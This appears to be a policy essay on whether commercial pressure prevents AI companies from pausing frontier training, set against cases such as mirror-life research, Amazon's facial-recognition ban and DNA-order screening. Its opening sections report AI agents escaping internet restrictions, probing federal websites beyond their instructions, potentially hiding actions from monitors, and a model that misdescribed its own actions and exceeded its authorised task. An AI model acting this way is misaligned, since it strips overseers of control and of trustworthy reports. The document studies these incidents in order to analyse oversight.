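Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas. By 8 September the company had revealed that it already had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. Days earlier, Pachocki had written that no company had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep expanding at maximum speed "for much longer", Axios reports. The pause had delayed some of OpenAI's work but had not stopped its models from improving.

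### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on its internet access during a training task. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further security tests. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

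The public learned of the wider pause on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the news came hours after OpenAI disclosed several other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI expected it would have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI said it had lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The company decided on the wider pause later, so some of its other training may have stopped for as little as six days.

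OpenAI seems to have used the time as promised. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and tightened its network restrictions. It reported that no agent had found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the company's monitors.

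OpenAI decided for itself that these repairs were enough and did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

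One company's pause can work without an outside referee, since its purpose is to give that company time to fix something. But a competitor that had paused on condition that OpenAI did the same would have had a serious complaint, because it might have stayed paused for three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had restarted.

### A model that OpenAI did not sell

On 28 September, while most of this training was on hold, OpenAI also said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October as part of ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

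OpenAI chose to forgo an improved product at a commercially awkward time. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference. GPT-6.1 Astra had largely overcome its predecessor's tendency to be lazy, an improvement customers would have noticed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

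Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI therefore did not lose everything it had spent on the model. On the same assumptions as before, each of the first few months of delay would cost the imaginary company a little under $5 billion in its first year, if no customers left.

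A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts want it to stay within its instructions and report honestly on its work. An agent that does neither is defective, so Zuckerberg's argument that companies already have a commercial reason to correct such behaviour applies well here. OpenAI also had legal and political reasons for caution. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June and was seeking a court order to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing that week on rogue AI agents.

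Still, OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before any customer had complained, and no law barred it from releasing the model. Its decision to withhold the model is better evidence of voluntary restraint than either of its training pauses, which both began after an agent had escaped its controls.

### What the delays probably cost

In November, soon after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed pretraining for at least six weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. The table applies the imaginary company's figures to the main cases, on the assumption that any delay in training delays growth by the same amount and that no customers leave.

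| Case | What stopped | Length | What continued | Revenue lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Sales, product work, smaller training runs | $2.3 billion (2.5%) |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Sales of existing models | $1.8 billion (2%) |
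| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | One month, for illustration | Sales of existing models, further training of the same base model | $4.8 billion (5%) |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales, small-scale research | $6.5 billion (7%) |

The costs should not be added together, because OpenAI's September pause and the shelved release overlapped, and a model whose training was delayed might not have gone on sale any sooner without the delay. The estimates are probably too high for short pauses, because a company can make up some of the delay by using the time to prepare data, fix software or plan experiments. They would be too low if customers had left for a competitor.

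Even so, the sums are large in ordinary terms, but small compared with the 23% of a year's revenue that the imaginary company would lose if it alone stopped training for three months. No frontier company had chosen to stop training for that long.

### How investors reacted

There is little sign that investors punished either company, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI is private, so it has no daily share price. Asianet Newsable found that amateur investors on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, were pessimistic about OpenAI after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but few of them were discussing the company, and they could not easily have bought or sold its shares.

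Larger investors are a better guide. OpenAI reportedly sought new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the same month as its second pause. It probably would not have sought so much if it thought its pauses had badly frightened investors, though seeking a valuation is different from getting it. OpenAI's reported revenue was also still rising, but nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the pauses.

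Anthropic's 5% rise on the day it announced its delay is the only direct reaction from a stock market. Investors may have thought that caution protected the company from an expensive accident, judged six weeks too short to matter, or responded to something else that day. The reactions may show only that a brief pause need not cause a financial crisis at a company with plenty of cash.

### Two explanations for the same conduct

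On the more hopeful reading, companies can forgo revenue for safety even while their competitors carry on. OpenAI stopped twice in three months, accepted a delay to its most important product and shelved the next one as a rival launched its own. Anthropic chose a longer delay within weeks of selling shares to the public, when it had strong reason to please its new investors. Nobody compelled either company to act. These decisions suggest that commercial stakes don't always make it too expensive for a single company to pause.

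A sceptic could point out that each company decided what to stop, when to stop it and when to start again, and kept selling its existing models. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed accidents that had embarrassed it and exposed it to lawsuits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Anthropic's narrower promise and OpenAI's right to relax its rules also fit this sceptical reading, since both companies remained free to continue when competition was closest.

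A short pause doesn't show that a company acted out of concern for the public, because a company that cared only about its own value would sometimes pause too. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by two weeks lowers its value by about 0.4%. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a company-destroying accident by more than 0.4 percentage points. After hundreds of its agents had attacked another business, OpenAI could easily have believed that two weeks of repairs would do that, but it could also have paused out of concern for the public.

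The argument that companies accept restraint only when it costs them little is strongest for the limits on hacking tools. It is weakest for GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay, because in both cases the companies gave up time that their rivals could use. But neither case shows what a company would do after several months, once customers had begun to leave and managers could see how much the company was losing.

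A harder test of restraint would be a model that endangered the public but satisfied its customers. GPT-6.1 Astra is not quite such a case, because its faults would also have harmed the people who bought it. A better example would be a model that worked well for users but could help its developer automate AI research faster than anyone could check the results. If a company held that model back for months and a competitor took the lead, concern for its own revenue could hardly explain the decision. If the company instead released the model with a promise of closer monitoring, that would support the more sceptical reading.

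It would also help to know whether a company stays stopped when its own tests show that it should. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described the most rigorous form of this as a goal and had not finished the rules. If it adopts them, outsiders could see whether OpenAI abandons a run that fails the test, repairs it or changes the test. Their judgement would be more reliable if an evaluator decided when the run could resume, or at least published an opinion before it resumed.

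Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead offers another test, though perhaps a rare one. The company would have to build a highly capable model, acknowledge its lead and let that lead shrink while it made the model safe. Its published accounts may provide evidence sooner. Anthropic must now report its results to shareholders, who should be able to see whether growth slowed after the November delay and whether the company chose to wait again once it knew how much the delay had cost.

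## Whether commercial money is the decisive obstacle

Every frontier AI company has a great deal of money at stake, and none has stopped training for as long as three months, but the money may not be the reason. Competition with China, doubts about the danger and uncertainty over when it would be safe to restart could each prevent a pause even if nobody stood to earn anything.

If money is the decisive obstacle, laboratories with nothing to sell should find it much easier to stop, and companies with a lot to sell should fail to stop even when everything else favours a pause. Nobody can test this by experiment on AI, but scientists and companies have held back in other fields where the commercial stakes were different.

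### Mirror life and Matthan's five conditions

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists urged their colleagues never to try.

Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They asked funders not to support the work and governments to consider laws against it. They also estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least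 a decade away and would require large investments.

Some of these scientists were giving up their own plans. The lawyer Rahul Matthan points out in a column for Mint that Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four leaders of a mirror-cell project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as late as 2019.

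Matthan thinks the restraint held because of five conditions:

1. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
2. No commercial capital had gone into the dangerous capability.
3. The community was small enough to coordinate.
4. No state had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
5. The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

He writes that some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life if all five conditions had not held at once. He thinks AI meets none of them. Most AI companies believe they can control the technology. When the March 2023 open letter appeared, they were already worth tens of billions of dollars. The AI community was large and divided, the United States and China had both made AI a national priority, and the companies' founders wanted to continue.

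One success cannot show that all five conditions were necessary. Mirror life has all five and AI, on Matthan's scoring, has none, so comparing them cannot show which conditions mattered. A better test of the effect of commercial capital would be a field that resembled mirror life in every way except that investors had put money into it.

The 1974 moratorium provides some evidence about the first condition. The biologists kept to the pause even though they disagreed about the hazard and many expected that suitable precautions would contain it. So a field can stop work for seven months without agreeing that harm would be uncontainable, though it may need that agreement before it gives up a line of work permanently.

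Matthan's list also leaves out how little the mirror-life scientists had to give up. Adamala and her colleagues thought mirror bacteria would bring only limited benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. They recommended no new restrictions on research into those molecules, which has already led to many useful products and drugs, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their proposal therefore left the commercial interest in mirror molecules alone. AI companies can sometimes separate the dangerous part from the profitable part, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities. But a pause in training would stop work on the more capable general model that they hope to sell next.

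Nobody has really tested the restraint on mirror bacteria, because nobody could have built one by 2026 even with plenty of money. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already made several of the basic parts, and that further progress could lower the cost and let more people attempt the rest. If a drug company decided in ten years that mirror bacteria were the cheapest way to make a valuable medicine, the agreement would face the kind of pressure that AI companies already face.

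### How AI scores in late 2026

Matthan's scoring describes the position in 2023 better than the position in late 2026:

| Condition | Mirror life, 2024 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2023, as Matthan scores it | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that harm would be uncontainable | Broad | No | No | Partial |
| No commercial capital | Yes | Nearly | No | No, and far more invested |
| Small community | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if only frontier companies count |
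| No contest between states | Yes | None evident | No | No, though talks have begun |
| Pioneers willing to stop | Yes | Yes, for a time | No | Some would slow down together |

The pioneers' views have changed the most. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported a slower pace. Unlike Adamala, none of them offered to abandon the work, and Amodei still calls a general halt undesirable. El Español cites the economist Paul Krugman, who suspects that Musk and Altman changed their minds because they expected the Democrats to gain power in Congress. If he is right, their support may last only as long as the political pressure does.

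People inside the companies also speak more openly about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, said he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems far more capable than people, Axios reports. Views still differ across the industry. Zuckerberg sees no need for a general slowdown, and Amodei believes companies can build powerful AI safely if they have enough time.

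The size of the community depends on who has to take part. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that only a "very tiny number of people" did recombinant DNA research in 1975. Now that the tools are cheap and widespread, he finds it hard to imagine another Asilomar, according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). Training a leading AI model, by contrast, costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so the huge investment that makes AI fail Matthan's second condition helps it meet the third.

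On this revised scoring, AI clearly fails only two conditions: no commercial capital and no contest between states. Two cases in which companies held back and governments were not racing each other can help separate these conditions.

### Amazon's ban on police use of facial recognition

In June 2020 Amazon imposed a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition, its face-matching software. In *We are implementing a one year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Groups that used the software to find missing children and trafficking victims could keep using it.

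No law required Amazon's ban. It came during nationwide protests over a police officer's killing of George Floyd, and after more than two years of campaigning by the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the ACLU of Washington. The ban was due to expire on 10 June 2021, but in May Amazon extended it until further notice without giving a reason.

Amazon did not say how much revenue it gave up, and Courthouse News reported that it was unclear how much police had used the software. The lost revenue was presumably tiny for a company with Amazon's retail and cloud businesses. IBM and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to police at about the same time. But most police departments bought from less well-known firms, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition*, so they could carry on much as before.

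Amazon held back even though those smaller firms could take its customers. A very large company can evidently do this when the product brings in little of its income, so a company's size is a poor guide to whether it will show restraint. But Amazon turned away only one group of customers. It kept selling the software to others and did not promise to stop improving it.

### Twenty years of screening DNA orders

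Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send. In 2002 scientists in New York used made-to-order DNA to produce a working poliovirus, which showed that someone with enough skill might not need a sample of a dangerous virus to recreate it. Some companies began to screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous microbes and checking who the customer was.

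Seven DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in the summer of 2006, partly for commercial reasons. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a 2004 law had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so loosely that manufacturers feared they might break it by accident. Also in 2006, a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The companies wanted to prevent misuse, but they also wanted sensible regulation in place before an accident led to worse rules.

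Competition soon tested the arrangement. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check of orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper, but less thorough, than having experts review doubtful orders. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two withdrew the idea by September. In November both helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules required expert review. No law forced them to back down, although the government was drafting guidance at the time.

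The government's 2010 guidance was also voluntary, yet a 2015 review found that compliance was pervasive. However, the cost of complying was growing relative to the price of an order, because DNA kept getting cheaper while the cost of checking an order stayed about the same. A hypothetical $10 check adds 5% to a $200 order but 20% to a $50 one. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* warned in 2017 that companies that screened "risk becoming uncompetitive".

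*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major nucleic acid suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, a condition for success set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). This suggests that coverage is still well short of that level.

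In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the government to make screening compulsory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Unlike the AI executives, the DNA manufacturers were asking for rules on their own business. A legal duty would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily.

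A White House policy of 5 November requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market.

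| Case | Revenue at risk | Who held back | What encouraged restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | Almost none | The few scientists interested in building mirror cells | Their own judgement and the expected refusal of funders | Since December 2024 |
| Police use of facial recognition | Undisclosed, probably very little | Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, but not many smaller firms | Protests and campaigning | For Amazon, one year, then extended with no end date |
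| Gene-synthesis screening | The cost of checks, plus customers who wanted faster or cheaper service | Seven companies in 2006 and most large suppliers by 2024 | Criticism from other companies, fear of liability and fear of harsher laws | About 20 years, but unevenly |

Commercial pressure therefore weakened screening without ending it. The DNA companies, like the biotechnology companies that followed the NIH Guidelines, accepted a precaution that let them keep selling. Nobody asked them to stop developing cheaper or faster ways to make DNA. A pause in AI training would require much more of companies, and these cases don't show whether money alone would prevent it.

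### Rivalry with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a different explanation in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. If he is right, the American government would want training to continue even if the companies made no money from it.

Rivalry with China is a good explanation for why Washington has not organised a long pause, but it explains less well why American companies have not arranged a short one. On ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap, the American companies could all stop for three months and still be ahead of China. Anthropic and OpenAI probably fear competition from each other more than from anyone else.

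The rivalry may also ease. Axios reported in September that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to begin a dialogue, which the American side called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. They had not agreed to slow anything down, but discussing incidents could help build the trust a joint pause would need.

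Companies can share safety rules while their governments compete, as they do in gene synthesis. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two large Chinese suppliers, take part in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen their orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, which gives foreign suppliers a strong reason to meet American standards. A Chinese AI developer that sells mainly at home would have less reason to do so.

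Money and national rivalry are also hard to separate. A company that profits from continuing has a financial reason to repeat the argument about China, and a government may fear falling behind partly because it expects AI to bring in a lot of money.

### Disagreement about the danger and the value of waiting

Even people who take the danger seriously may not think a pause is worth its cost. Suppose a company shared Hubinger's view and put the risk of catastrophe at 10% over ten years. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.26% every three months. In the earlier worked example, a three-month joint pause lowered a company's value by 2.5%. A company that cared only about its own value would not give up 2.5% to avoid a 0.26% chance of losing everything. To agree to the pause, a company would have to consider the catastrophe about ten times as bad as its own destruction.

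The answer changes if the company uses the pause to make later models safer. If three months of work reduced the risk over the decade from 10% to 7%, the pause would be worth 3% of the company's value and cost 2.5%. So the decision depends heavily on how much researchers could improve safety during the pause. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two, but someone else could agree with him about the danger and still expect the time to be wasted.

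The mirror-life scientists overcame a similar disagreement. Most were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria posed a major risk, but they changed their minds after specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields examined the evidence together in a 299-page technical report. They also had less reason to doubt that stopping was worthwhile, because they expected few benefits from continuing.

The potential benefits of AI are far larger. Matthan argues that a broad AI pause would slow biology, immunology and ecology, the sciences that revealed the danger of mirror life. This loss would not appear in an AI company's accounts, and a public laboratory would have to weigh it too.

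The moratorium of 1974 went ahead despite disagreement about the danger, but it was short and cost little. People probably need to be more certain of the danger to accept a more expensive pause, so larger commercial stakes make the same disagreement harder to overcome.

### No agreed test for starting again

Companies may also hesitate to stop because nobody can tell them what would allow them to restart. The biologists of 1974 had a meeting planned, and most of them could imagine what a safe experiment would look like. The mirror-life scientists avoided the problem by proposing that nobody build mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe.

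Testing safety is difficult even when the task is much narrower than judging an AI model. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* finds that there is no agreed way to check whether a DNA supplier screens effectively, and that regulators hesitate to enforce screening without one. The policy of November 2026 assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards and test suppliers, about 20 years after companies began to screen. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts the institute will get enough money to do this in time.

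An AI company that agreed to wait for a trusted test could be waiting for years. Investors would have to allow for that, so they might react badly even to a pause that turned out to last only three months. Better tests would therefore reduce the commercial cost of a pause as well as the danger.

Yet the lack of a test cannot explain why companies have not tried a joint pause with a fixed end date. Such a pause might achieve less, but nobody would have to settle the scientific question first.

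### The same laboratories without customers

Would OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pause if governments had paid for frontier AI from the start? In this scenario, they would be public laboratories with the same researchers, chips and models, but no products, shareholders or lenders.

If one government funded all the AI laboratories and had no foreign rival, a pause of a few months would be fairly easy. The government could tell every laboratory to stop on the same day and refuse money to any that disobeyed. No customers would leave, and competition law would not prevent the pause. The hypothetical company described earlier paid $2 billion a month for training capacity, so three idle months would waste about $6 billion, compared with the $20.6 billion of revenue it lost by pausing on its own. Researchers would still compete to be first, and some might cheat, as some scientists with public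 grants did in the 1970s. But after an accident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, a government could plausibly order a longer pause than any the companies have chosen.

Public laboratories in rival countries would be under much more pressure to continue. In October 1949 the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. No company stood to lose customers, but the Soviet Union had recently tested its first atomic bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. A government that shared Bessent's fear of China would probably tell its AI laboratories to continue too, and it might be able to keep their work secret more easily than a company can.

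So the publicly funded laboratories would probably accept a pause of some months, but not one of several years unless China stopped too. Removing commercial money would help, but it would not be enough for a long pause.

The comparison has a weakness, because governments might never have spent as much on laboratories that sold nothing. The large technology companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips mainly because they expect to earn the money back. Without that expectation, AI might have developed more slowly, and the question of a pause might not have arisen for another decade. Commercial money may therefore have done more to hasten the danger than to prevent a pause.

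Suppose instead that the companies keep their customers and investors but the other obstacles disappear. China agrees to stop on the same terms, every leading developer accepts that the danger is high, and evaluators have a test everyone trusts. A joint three-month pause would then cost each company about 2.5% of its value. Executives who say they would stop if their rivals did would have little excuse to refuse.

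But a three-year pause, at the same 10% return, would lower each company's value by about a quarter, and a company that owed large fixed payments for computing capacity might not survive it. Commercial stakes alone could defeat a pause that long.
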